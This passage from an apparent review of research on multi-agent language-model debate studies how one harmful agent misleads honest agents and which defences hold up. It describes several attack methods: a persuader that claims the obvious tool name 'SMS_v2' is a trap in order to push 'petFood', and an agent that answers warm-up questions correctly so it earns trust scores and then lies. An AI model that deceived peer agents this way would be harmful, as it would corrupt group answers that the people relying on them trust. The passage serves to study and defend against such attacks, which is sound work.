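This value stays above one half only if w is below a / (1 − a), which is 0.25 in the example. If each agent listens equally to all the others, w is 1 divided by the number of other agents. A group of five settles at exactly one half, so the group needs at least six members for honest agents to keep favouring the right answer.

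| Agents, one harmful | Share of listening (w) | Honest belief after two exchanges | Settled belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

In this model, the group is safer with more agents and fewer rounds. Extra agents dilute both the harmful agent's vote and its influence on the other votes. But they help only by reducing w, and a persuasive agent can win more than an equal share of attention. If its messages count twice as much as an honest agent's, the group needs nine members instead of six, and if they count three times as much, it needs twelve. If honest agents have no attachment to their first answers (a = 0), they eventually adopt the harmful agent's belief in a group of any size, and adding members only delays this.

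### How closely language models follow the averages

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) fitted a version of this model to debates among language models. This version adds a weight for the agent's current belief, since an agent may be slow to change its mind as well as attached to its first answer. If each honest agent in the three-agent example gave its current belief half of the weight not given to its first answer, belief would settle at 0.50 instead of 0.33.

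The researchers tested six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 common-sense questions and 100 questions about choosing a software tool. Agents answered alone, then exchanged messages for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option each time. The researchers fitted the averaging weights afterwards, as the agents did no averaging themselves. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² ranged from 0.85 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When they fitted the weights to the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97.

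Beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, so predicting the last three rounds is easier than predicting a debate from its start. A good fit also doesn't explain why beliefs move, because the weight w combines everything that makes a speaker influential. A large w may reflect a strong argument, a confident tone or persistence, so the model can describe persuasion and conformity equally well.

Some results fit simple averaging less well. The next table shows attack success in groups of six on the common-sense questions, for honest agents instructed to be very or moderately agreeable. Attack success is the share of honest agents that switched from a right answer to a wrong one, counting only questions where every honest agent ended with the right answer when there was no attack. In a star, every message passes through one central agent.

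| Model | Agreeableness | Harmful agent at centre of star | Everyone reads everyone | Harmful agent at edge of star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Very | 99% | 92% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Moderately | 56% | 25% | 14% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Very | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 120B | Moderately | 15% | 10% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini | Very | 78% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | Moderately | 34% | 8% | 5% |

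According to the model, agents that yield more readily should always lose more right answers. Gemini's agents did, but agreeable gpt-oss and GPT-5 mini agents lost slightly fewer when they could read everyone. They seem to have followed the majority instead of averaging. Following the majority kept them right when they could read four honest peers, but made them wrong when they heard only the harmful agent.

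The persuasive skill of honest agents also mattered. When all agents could read each other, instructing moderately agreeable Gemini agents to argue more persuasively lowered attack success on the common-sense questions from 63% to 25%. Attack success fell from 21% to 6% for Qwen3 235B but did not change for Ministral.

### How much extra agents help

Abedini and colleagues also found that attacks generally succeeded less often as groups grew from four to eight agents, though the decline was smallest when the harmful agent was at the centre of a star. *When Allies Turn Foes* (Zhang, Kan and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed figures for groups with one or two harmful agents and one to five honest ones. The next table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, between the first and third rounds in groups with one harmful agent, on 100 questions about general knowledge, medicine and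 common sense. The first row gives the fall in honest agents' belief that the averaging model predicts with a = 0.2 and equal listening.

| | 1 honest agent | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging model | 80 | 56 | 41 | 32 | 26 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58 | 45 | 34 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52 | 32 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 31 | 16 | 7 | 6 |
| QwQ 32B | 14 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The rates at which the loss declines are easier to compare than its levels, because honest agents in the averaging model start out certain of the right answer, while real agents start with some wrong answers. Going from one honest agent to five cuts the loss to about a third in the averaging model, slightly less than a third for GPT-3.5, about a seventh for GPT-4.1 mini and about a tenth for Llama. An honest majority protected the two stronger models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama, better than averaging would,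 perhaps because their agents followed the majority or judged the arguments better.

Even so, every group was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Amayuelas and colleagues found the same in their 2024 tests, but groups of all sizes declined by about the same proportion. The averaging model predicts a smaller decline in larger groups, which is what Zhang and colleagues observed. Losses of a few points in either study should be interpreted cautiously, because they amount to a few questions and honest groups also lose some right answers.

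If the proportion of harmful agents among an honest agent's peers matters most, adding honest agents should offset adding harmful ones. A rough check of the data is consistent with this, as each model's losses were similar when the proportion was the same. Half of an honest agent's peers are harmful in a group with one harmful and two honest agents, and also in a group with two harmful and three honest agents. GPT-3.5 lost 45 points in both groups, GPT-4.1 mini lost 32 and 30, and Llama lost 31 and 29. When a third of the peers were harmful, GPT-3.5 lost 34 and 39 points, GPT-4.1 mini lost 13 in both cases, and Llama lost 16 and 13.

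QwQ, a model that reasons at length before answering, is the exception. It lost 5 points with one harmful agent and 24 with two, although half of its peers were harmful in both cases. It may easily dismiss a lone wrong argument but give much more weight to two agents that support each other. For such a model, doubling the size of the group would not make up for a second harmful agent. In Ko and colleagues' results, the largest losses came near the point where harmful peers became a majority, which also suggests that the number of harmful peers can matter in a way that simple averages don't show.

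### More rounds and the order of speaking

Extra rounds give honest agents more chances to correct one another, but they also give a harmful agent more chances to repeat itself. In the averaging model, extra rounds do more harm than good whenever the honest agents all start out right, so stopping early limits the damage. If some start out wrong, stopping early may also keep them from learning the answer.

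The order in which agents speak affects how far an argument spreads within a round. Zhang and colleagues compared three orders. Groups resisted best when all agents revised at the same time, as in the protocol of Du and colleagues. They resisted worst when agents spoke in turn from the start, because later speakers could read both the harmful message and the replies of agents already swayed by it. Resistance was in between when agents first answered alone and then took turns.

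Under the model, these differences seem to have two causes. Taking turns after an independent first round should only speed up the decline, since beliefs still settle at the same value. But if an agent reads the harmful message before it has answered, the message can shape its first belief, and the agent stays attached to that belief. An independent first round could therefore give lasting protection, while having agents revise at the same time may only delay the harm.

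Zhang and colleagues also found that a harmful agent had less effect when it joined late than when it took part from the beginning. They kept it out for three rounds, by which time the honest agents had usually agreed, and then let it argue for three more. The averaging model does not predict this, because an agent's weights stay the same however long it has held a belief. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, the weights change, because every earlier message for an answer makes the next one count for less. Joining late would also make it harder for an agent with the right answer to correct honest agents who have agreed on a wrong one.

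Ju and colleagues ran the longest test of extra rounds, using their trained attacker and the consensus game in which honest agents try to agree on a number. With four honest agents, 39.0% of games ended in agreement within 10 rounds without an attack and 15.5% with one. Within 50 rounds, these shares rose to 64.4% and 35.0%. With eight honest agents, 55.4% of games ended in agreement within 50 rounds without an attack and 38.4% with one. The extra rounds helped every group, but more than 60% of attacked games still had no agreement after 50 rounds. Results varied considerably between repeated runs, and the attack did not consistently do less harm to larger groups.

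Long debates should help honest agents more in this game than in question answering. The honest agents win, and the game ends, as soon as they agree on any number. In a debate with a fixed number of rounds, agents that agree on the right answer can still abandon it later.

### Who can reach whom

Connections matter in the model because they change w. An agent that hears only the harmful agent has w = 1, and its belief settles at a, which is 0.2 in the example. If the harmful agent is at the centre of a star, every honest agent is in this position, however many there are. If the harmful agent is at the edge, it reaches the others only through an honest centre, which also hears from the other honest agents. The next table compares the predictions for six agents with the attack success that Abedini and colleagues measured, averaged over models, question sets and instructions.

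| Position of the harmful agent | Settled honest belief in the model, a = 0.2 | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.20 | 65% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.56 | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 0.72 on average | 24% |

The order is the same in both columns. Many systems have a central agent that assigns work and collects results, so the first row describes a common design.

Abedini and colleagues also derive conditions for what they call a hijacked consensus, in which the harmful agent's belief determines more than half of the group's average belief. For N agents that all read one another, this happens when

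w > ((N − 2) / N) × a / (1 − a)

Here, a is the pull of the first belief after adjusting for how slowly the agent changes its mind. The average includes the harmful agent's own belief, so this limit is stricter than the earlier one of a / (1 − a), and the example needs seven agents instead of six. In a group of six, honest agents settle at 0.56, but the harmful agent's belief of 0 lowers the average to 0.46. The two limits become almost equal in large groups. If the harmful agent is at the centre of a large star, it takes over whenever a is below one half.

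A harmful agent at the edge of a star network has less influence than one at the center, but it can still persuade the whole group. In one debate, Gemini 3 Flash agents had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five honest agents first chose the right one, SMS_v2. The harmful agent, at the edge of the star, argued for a tool named petFood. It claimed that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the system's internal name for the messaging tool. The central agent switched to petFood after one exchange, and the other four honest agents switched after the next. All five still chose petFood when the debate ended eight exchanges later.

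In the consensus game, by contrast, a harmful agent linked to only one other agent did no measurable harm. Ju and colleagues tested six layouts, each with five honest agents and a sixth that was either neutral or harmful.

| Layout | Agreement within 20 rounds, sixth agent neutral | Sixth agent harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Ring | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Line, sixth agent in the middle | 12.9% | 2.5% |
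| Line, sixth agent at the end | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Star, sixth agent at the centre | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Star, sixth agent at the edge | 80.4% | 88.1% |

The attacker was harmless at the end of the line and at the edge of the star, but neither result shows that a single link is safe. In the line, the honest agents almost never agreed anyway, so the attacker had little to disrupt. In the star, its only link was to a central agent instructed to be stubborn. In the petFood debate, by contrast, the central agent gave way and the others followed it. The harm a single link allows therefore depends on the agent at the other end. Ju and colleagues also trained their attacker in a group where everyone read everyone, and one trained for the edge of a star might do better.

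### Scoring agents by their record

A system can keep its connections but make agents listen less to those that are often wrong. Abedini and colleagues tested this by having the system's owner give each agent a trust score, which appeared beside its messages. The other agents were instructed to rank their peers by this score and follow the most trusted.

The scores came from questions whose answers the owner already knew. In one version, agents answered ten warm-up questions, and each agent's score was fixed at the square of its accuracy, so 80% accuracy gave a score of 0.64. In a second version, every agent started at 0.5 and the owner updated the scores after a random fifth of the real questions. A third version combined the two. The table gives attack success with and without these defences. In the last two rows, the harmful agent answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying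 afterwards.

| Defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss 120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Random checks | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
| Warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Warm-up, agent hides its aim | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Warm-up and random checks, agent hides its aim | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

Against an agent that always lied, the scores worked well except for MiniMax, which did worse with random checks. Against one that hid its aim, fixed scores did far more harm than having no defence. In the model, this happens because the harmful agent can earn a higher score than the honest ones. If it scores 1 and they score 0.64, its share of listening in a group of six rises from 0.20 to 0.28, past the example's limit of 0.25. The instruction to follow the most trusted agent probably raised that share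 much further.

Random checks undid most of that damage, but three of the five models still did worse than they did with no defence. The checks also score only the answer an agent gives before discussion, so an agent that answered correctly alone and then argued for a wrong answer would keep its good score.

According to the abstract of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, the defence reduces harmful influence without sacrificing cooperation. Attack success cannot show that cooperation is preserved, because it covers only questions that honest groups already get right. On harder questions, a less trusted agent may be right when the agent with the best record is wrong.

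### What honest agents lose with fewer connections

A link that carries a false argument also carries corrections. In a debate of three rounds, agents exchange messages twice, so information can travel at most two links. If only one agent in a ring of six has the right answer, the agent opposite is three links away and would never receive it. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, they all receive the answer after one exchange. This full network takes more compute, since six agents read 30 messages per exchange, compared with 12 in a ring and 10 in a star.

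In the consensus game, groups with fewer links agreed less often even with no harmful agent. Groups in which everyone read everyone agreed in 38.4% of games, compared with 10.9% for rings and 2.6% to 12.9% for lines. Having fewer links reduced agreement in rings more than the attack reduced it in fully connected groups. The agents were agreeing on an arbitrary number, so these figures don't show how many right answers a sparse debate would lose. Slower agreement might even help in question answering, by keeping agents from adopting one another's mistakes.

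The star with a stubborn, honest agent at its centre reached agreement most often, at 80.4%, probably because the agents around it could move to its number. In a debate, that layout would combine few links, quick agreement and some protection from a harmful agent at the edge. But the group's answer would depend almost entirely on the central agent, and an honest, stubborn agent can still be wrong.

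## Can honest agents resist false arguments and still accept true ones?

Debate improves on a plain vote only when agents drop wrong answers after reading better ones. Harmful agents exploit the same willingness to change answers, so a defence that simply makes agents stubborn protects them from false arguments but also removes the benefit of debate.

### Answers abandoned and answers corrected

Every defence should therefore report two rates:

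Abandonment rate = right answers that became wrong / answers that were right at the start

Correction rate = wrong answers that became right / answers that were wrong at the start

Suppose that an agent starts out right with probability p, and call its abandonment rate A and its correction rate C. After the discussion, its chance of being right is

p × (1 − A) + (1 − p) × C

Discussion helps an agent that is right with probability p only if C / A is greater than p / (1 − p), where C is the rate at which it corrects its mistakes and A is the rate at which it gives up right answers. An agent that is right half the time gains if C is greater than A. One that is right 80% of the time has four right answers to lose for every mistake it could correct, so C must be more than four times A. At 90%, C must be more than nine times A. More accurate agents therefore have to be more selective about what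 they accept.

How often an agent abandons a right answer or corrects a wrong one depends on the arguments it hears. A fair test measures the first with arguments for wrong answers and the second with equally good arguments for right ones. Tan and colleagues ran such a test on nine models, with three turns of persuasion. They used questions from MMLU-Pro and from SALAD-Bench, a multiple-choice set on safety topics such as misinformation and toxic language.

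| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 51.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 12.5% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Pro | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 94.2% | 71.7% |

GPT-4o lost about half of its right answers on MMLU-Pro, which left it with an accuracy of 27.3%. On safety questions, it kept most of its right answers but also most of its wrong ones. Llama gave in on MMLU-Pro whether its own answer was right or wrong, and on safety questions it abandoned right answers more readily than it corrected wrong ones. Five of the seven open models shared that pattern.

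Newer versions of open models were often easier to mislead than older ones. On safety questions, Llama 3 8B abandoned 80.6% of its correct answers, while its successor abandoned 94.2%. Anyone who runs a debating system should therefore measure again, after changing the model, how often agents resist false arguments and how often they accept true ones.

### Warnings and other instructions

The simplest defence is to warn agents in the prompt that some of them might be trying to mislead the others. A warning like this, tested in 2024, helped most models but not enough.

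In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems*, Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues (2026) tested more pointed warnings. A leader had to calculate the pressure loss in a water pipe with help from one adviser, both running on GPT-4o mini. The calculation needs a friction factor, which here is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, a quantity that describes the flow. The adviser insisted on 25 instead of 64, which lowers the result from the correct 0.32 pascals to 0.125. The two agents could exchange messages up to five times, and the leader reviewed its decision before making it final.

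With no warning, the leader accepted the wrong formula every time. It rejected the adviser's answer in about 30% of trials when its instructions described the adviser as imprecise, and in 47% when they included a warning about misleading advice. Adding that the adviser's suggestions had been wrong in the past raised the figure to 63%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The largest gain came from keeping the ordinary warning but removing the request for concise replies, after which the leader rejected the wrong answer in up to 87% of trials.

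We can learn little from these figures about whether the leader could still use good advice. The adviser was always wrong, and Wiesmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a leader that rejects all advice may do better in this setting. Any answer that differed from the adviser's also counted as a successful "rejection", even if it was wrong. The warning also identified the harmful agent, which the operator of a real group usually cannot do.

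Allowing longer replies avoids most of these problems. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that a leader allowed to write more solves the problem itself first and then notices the error. This requires some extra text, but agents do not have to distrust anyone. By contrast, the honest agents that accepted a false sum in the debates run by Ju and colleagues had only one to three sentences for their reasoning.

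In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) compared an instruction and training as defences against persuasion in six models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and hate speech, then read up to four persuasive messages for the opposite answer. The instruction told them to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. The training used 400 conversations in which the same model had given way, and taught it to point out the rhetorical tactics and resist. The table shows robustness, the share of questions on which a model did not switch from right to wrong.

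| Model | No defence | Instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction helped every model, by between 3 and 36 points. Training barely helped the two Llama models, even though it used their own failures, and the larger one gained less than the smaller. A defence that works on one model may therefore not protect another.

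Robustness in this sense counts only abandoned answers, so a model that refused every correction would score 100%. For the instruction to work as intended, a model must also know which of its answers are correct. A model that is confidently wrong could follow the instruction by defending its mistake.

Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a more balanced instruction, asking it to accept correct information and avoid being swayed by information that might be wrong. On safety questions, abandonment fell from 94.2% to 81.1% and correction rose from 71.7% to 87.3%. On MMLU-Pro, abandonment fell by less than 2 points.

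### Asking agents how sure they are

People who repeatedly state an opinion tend to hold it more firmly. Huang and colleagues tested whether the same is true of language models by asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 5 with every answer. With the ratings, robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o mini's robustness fell by 18.7 points on average. On hate speech, with a persuader that used no special strategy, Qwen 2.5 7B's robustness fell from 61.1% to 4.9%.

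The effect was not universal. Mistral 7B gained 36 points on general facts, and Llama 3.2 3B also became somewhat harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues suggest that having a model rate its confidence may bring out hidden doubts, or that the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep its answer, but they did not test these explanations.

The ratings could still be useful as a warning, because a model's confidence had usually declined over the turns before it changed its answer. Huang and colleagues recommend measuring uncertainty separately from generating answers. An operator could do this by asking a copy of the agent for the rating and keeping it out of the debate. This would require one more reply per agent in each round.

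### Hiding who wrote each answer

Agents may give weight to an answer because of who wrote it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, distinguish agents that adopt a peer's view uncritically from agents that cling to their own earlier answer because it is theirs. Across several models and question sets, they found that agents agreed uncritically with peers far more often than they clung to their own answers. The researchers' earlier model of debate counted every answer equally, but this one weights an answer by whether it is the agent's own or a peer's. As a remedy, they remove the identifying labels from the prompt, so that an agent cannot tell its own previous answer from the others.

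They propose the method as a way to reduce bias, but it could either weaken or strengthen an attack. Suppose that two honest agents are certain of the right answer and a harmful agent argues for a wrong one. If hiding authorship led an honest agent to give all three answers equal weight, it would be 67% sure of the right one. Hiding authorship would therefore help an agent that otherwise ignored its own answer and averaged the two it received, because that agent would be only 50% sure. But it would hurt an agent that otherwise gave half the weight to its own answer, lowering its confidence from 75% to 67%.

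Operators therefore need to know which bias their agents have. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that three small models gave extra weight to their own previous answers, so which bias is more common may depend on the model and how the bias is measured.

Removing labels takes only a small change to the program that runs the debate, and it takes away a harmful agent's impressive title. The agent can still claim in its message that it is an expert or that everyone agrees. Without labels, honest agents also can't tell that one participant has made the same claim in every round, or use trust scores shown beside each name. An operator who wants both anonymity and adjustable trust would therefore have to apply the scores outside the agents' prompts, for example in the final vote.

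### Filtering what agents read

Another approach is to hide suspicious messages before honest agents revise their answers. Ju and colleagues adapted three filters from research on groups in which some members may fail or lie.

With the first filter, W-MSR, every honest agent ignores one dissenting message per round, the one whose answer has the least support among the messages it received. CP-WBFT measures confidence by the probability a model gave its chosen answer, and hides a message if the speaker was less confident than the reader. SAC uses another model to rate the reliability of each message, including the reader's own, and the reader ignores the lowest-rated message if it scores below the reader's own. The next table gives the honest agents' final accuracy under each filter, with and without the trained attacker.

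| Filter | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Support (W-MSR) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Reliability (SAC) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Confidence (CP-WBFT) | 67.9% | 32.3% |

Filtering by support roughly halved the damage, from 43.5 points to 22.3. If all three honest agents start with the right answer, each ignores the harmful message at once, so most of the remaining loss probably came from questions on which they disagreed. Once one honest agent supports the wrong answer, the filter can exclude the right one. For example, an agent that holds the wrong answer and reads two messages for it and one for the right answer will ignore the correct message.

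The confidence filter compares the speaker's confidence with the reader's, so an honest agent that is unsure of its own answer may still read the harmful message. That agent is also the most likely to be persuaded. The filter has this weakness even though it should have suited this attack, in which the harmful agent had to defend an answer to which its own model usually gave a low probability.

Without an attack, each filter lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The filters could still have prevented some corrections if they also kept agents from abandoning some right answers. In the game where agents try to agree on a number, filtering by reliability reduced agreement from 45.8% to 25.1% with no attacker, while filtering by confidence raised it to 71.5%. Under attack, agreement was about 14% with either filter or with none.

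The filters differ in the information and computation they need. Counting support requires only the agents' answers and an estimate of how many agents are harmful. Reading confidence requires access to the probabilities inside every agent's model, which the owner of an outside agent may not provide. Rating reliability took 12 extra model calls per round in the number game, even with only three honest agents.

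Ju and colleagues also had the model used for the honest agents read each finished debate and name the harmful agent, if there was one. It identified the persuader trained by Bozdag and colleagues in 58.7% of debates, but the attacker Ju and colleagues trained in only 13.0%. In debates without an attacker, it named an honest agent 20.5% of the time. Removing every agent it named would therefore expel some honest agents and leave the attacker from Ju and colleagues in place in most of its debates.

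### Training for both rates

Training changes the agent itself, which filters and instructions do not. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) showed early on that training can change both how often an agent resists false arguments and how often it accepts true ones, and that training for only one tends to make the other worse.

Two small models discussed trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, some agreeable and some resistant. This produced a tree of alternative conversations. A reply earned a point if its own answer was right, and further points for every right answer later in its branch. Preference training then taught a model to favour the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. One version used only examples of resisting wrong arguments, another used only examples of accepting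 right ones, and a third used both in equal numbers.

| Training | Llama 3.1 70B: abandoned | Corrected | Llama 3.1 8B: abandoned | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 61.5% | 72.9% | 59.2% |
| Accept only | 58.3% | 66.2% | 72.4% | 57.4% |
| Resist only | 49.3% | 13.7% | 45.3% | 19.4% |
| Both | 19.6% | 68.7% | 38.3% | 60.2% |

Models trained only to resist false arguments lost most of their ability to accept corrections. The larger model also didn't keep more of its right answers, probably because it learned to refuse questions in some training runs. Balanced training helped both models keep more right answers and accept more corrections, so an agent can become harder to mislead without becoming more stubborn.

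It seems to have done this by teaching the models to compare the two answers. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues examined the trained 8B model, they could predict about 96% of its decisions from the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either message sounded made no significant difference. This protects well against a harmful agent that relies on a confident tone, but less well when the model already gives the false answer a substantial probability.

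The same training also helped in pairs with no harmful agent. Without it, when the 70B model debated the 8B model, the pair's accuracy was 8.7 points lower if the larger model answered first, because it was then the first to read the other's answer and give way. Training the larger model in both directions raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2% and removed most of the difference between the two answering orders.

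Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way, with model replies written by GPT-4o mini.

| Training | MMLU-Pro: abandoned | Corrected | Safety: abandoned | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Resist only | 6.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Both | 73.5% | 89.4% | 14.0% | 70.3% |

On safety questions, balanced training raised accuracy under misleading pressure from 4.2% to 76.5% and hardly changed the correction rate. The same training raised accuracy under pressure only from 1.3% to 9.9% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions require specialist knowledge and are closer to the ones debating groups usually answer.

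The best choice depends on how often agents will meet a misleading argument. If honest persuaders always argue for the right answer and harmful ones always for a wrong one, Tan and colleagues' figures imply that the untrained model is most accurate on MMLU-Pro when fewer than 40% of persuaders are harmful. Balanced training is best between 40% and 66%, and training only to resist is best above 66%. On safety questions, resist-only training is best once about a third of persuaders are harmful. One reason is that both kinds of training raised the model's accuracy before persuasion from 72% to about 90%, which left few mistakes to correct. Honest agents in a real debate are sometimes wrong, so these calculations somewhat overstate the benefit of being open to persuasion.

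### Training against the attacker

Ju and colleagues report the strongest defence against their own attack. They ran the trained attacker against the honest agents and saved the conversation each time an honest agent had to reply. They then looked up the answer that the same agent had given in the same round of a debate on the same question without an attacker. The honest model wrote several replies to each saved conversation, and preference training taught it to favour replies that matched the answer from the attacker-free debate over replies that didn't. About 5,650 pairs of replies were enough, and nobody had to supply the correct answers.

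Under attack, the trained agents gave the right final answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 25.4% for ordinary agents. Against the persuader that Bozdag and colleagues had trained, they scored 68.1%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary agents. That persuader was not used in their training, so they had evidently learned more than to recognize one attacker's style. Without an attack, their accuracy was 71.3%, slightly above the 68.9% of ordinary agents.

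However, Ju and colleagues acknowledge that they did not retrain the harmful agent against any of their defences. It still relied on a model of how ordinary agents react, which may be wrong about hardened ones. A harmful agent that belongs to the group could observe the hardened agents and train again. The researchers estimate that the original attack needed about 3,000 recorded debates and slightly fewer live ones, so a second attempt would be feasible. The 68.8% therefore shows how well the hardened agents resist an attack designed for ordinary agents, and an attack designed for them could do more harm.

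The accuracy without an attack does not show whether the hardened agents still accept good corrections. Agents would score 71.3% if they started there and never changed an answer. They would also score 71.3% if they started at 65% and, during debate, abandoned 6.5% of their right answers and corrected 30% of their wrong ones.

The training method gives some reason to expect that agents stay open to true arguments. The answer an agent learned to repeat came from the same round of the clean debate, so it reflected any corrections that honest peers had already made. An agent that always kept its first answer would not always have matched it. But if the agent had been wrong in the clean debate, the training rewarded it for staying wrong. In the attacked debates, the most persistent agent was also always defending a false answer, so the hardened agents may have learned to dismiss any forceful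 dissenter, including an honest one who is the only member of the group with the right answer.

A direct test would have a persuader, trained in the same way, argue for the right answer. It would join groups whose honest agents all started with the same wrong answer, and the researchers would compare how often ordinary and hardened agents switched to the right one. If hardened agents switched less often, the researchers could add training examples in which the lone dissenter is right, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did with their balanced data. This would require right answers for the training questions, which the present method does not need.

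Adversarial training demands more of an operator than the other defences. The operator must be able to retrain the agents, and needs a capable attacker to train them against and clean debates on the same questions for comparison. A new model would need the whole procedure again, and the poor results for Llama in Huang and colleagues' study suggest that it may not work equally well on every model. An operator also cannot retrain agents that belong to someone else.

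### Keeping the first votes

An operator can limit the damage from persuasion without changing the agents, by saving each agent's answer before it reads the others' messages. A vote on those answers often does about as well as a debate, and later arguments can't alter it.

In the 2024 attacks by Amayuelas and colleagues on TruthfulQA debates, returning to the first vote would have recovered all 25.6 points of accuracy that groups of GPT-3.5 agents lost during the discussion. For GPT-4o, it would have lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, because the discussion had corrected more wrong majorities than it had overturned right ones. Returning to the first vote protects only against persuasion, because that vote still includes the harmful agent's own.

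Always using the first vote would lose every correction made during debate, just as completely stubborn agents would. The operator can keep more of them by accepting the debate's answer when it matches the first vote and investigating when it does not. In the debate about the Python sum, the saved votes would have shown that three agents had independently chosen 10 before anyone argued for 12. Doing the addition by hand or with a calculator would then have settled the question. For questions without such a quick check, the operator needs another source of evidence or a person who knows enough to decide.

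Saved answers also let the operator measure the two rates, by mixing questions with known answers into ordinary work and comparing each agent's first and last answers. Ordinary debates show only how agents behave when nobody is attacking them, so some test debates should include a planted agent that argues for a wrong answer, and others should include an equally persuasive agent that argues for the right answer. The correction rate needs the larger sample, because if agents start out right 80% of the time, 100 answers contain only about 20 mistakes that a good argument could correct.
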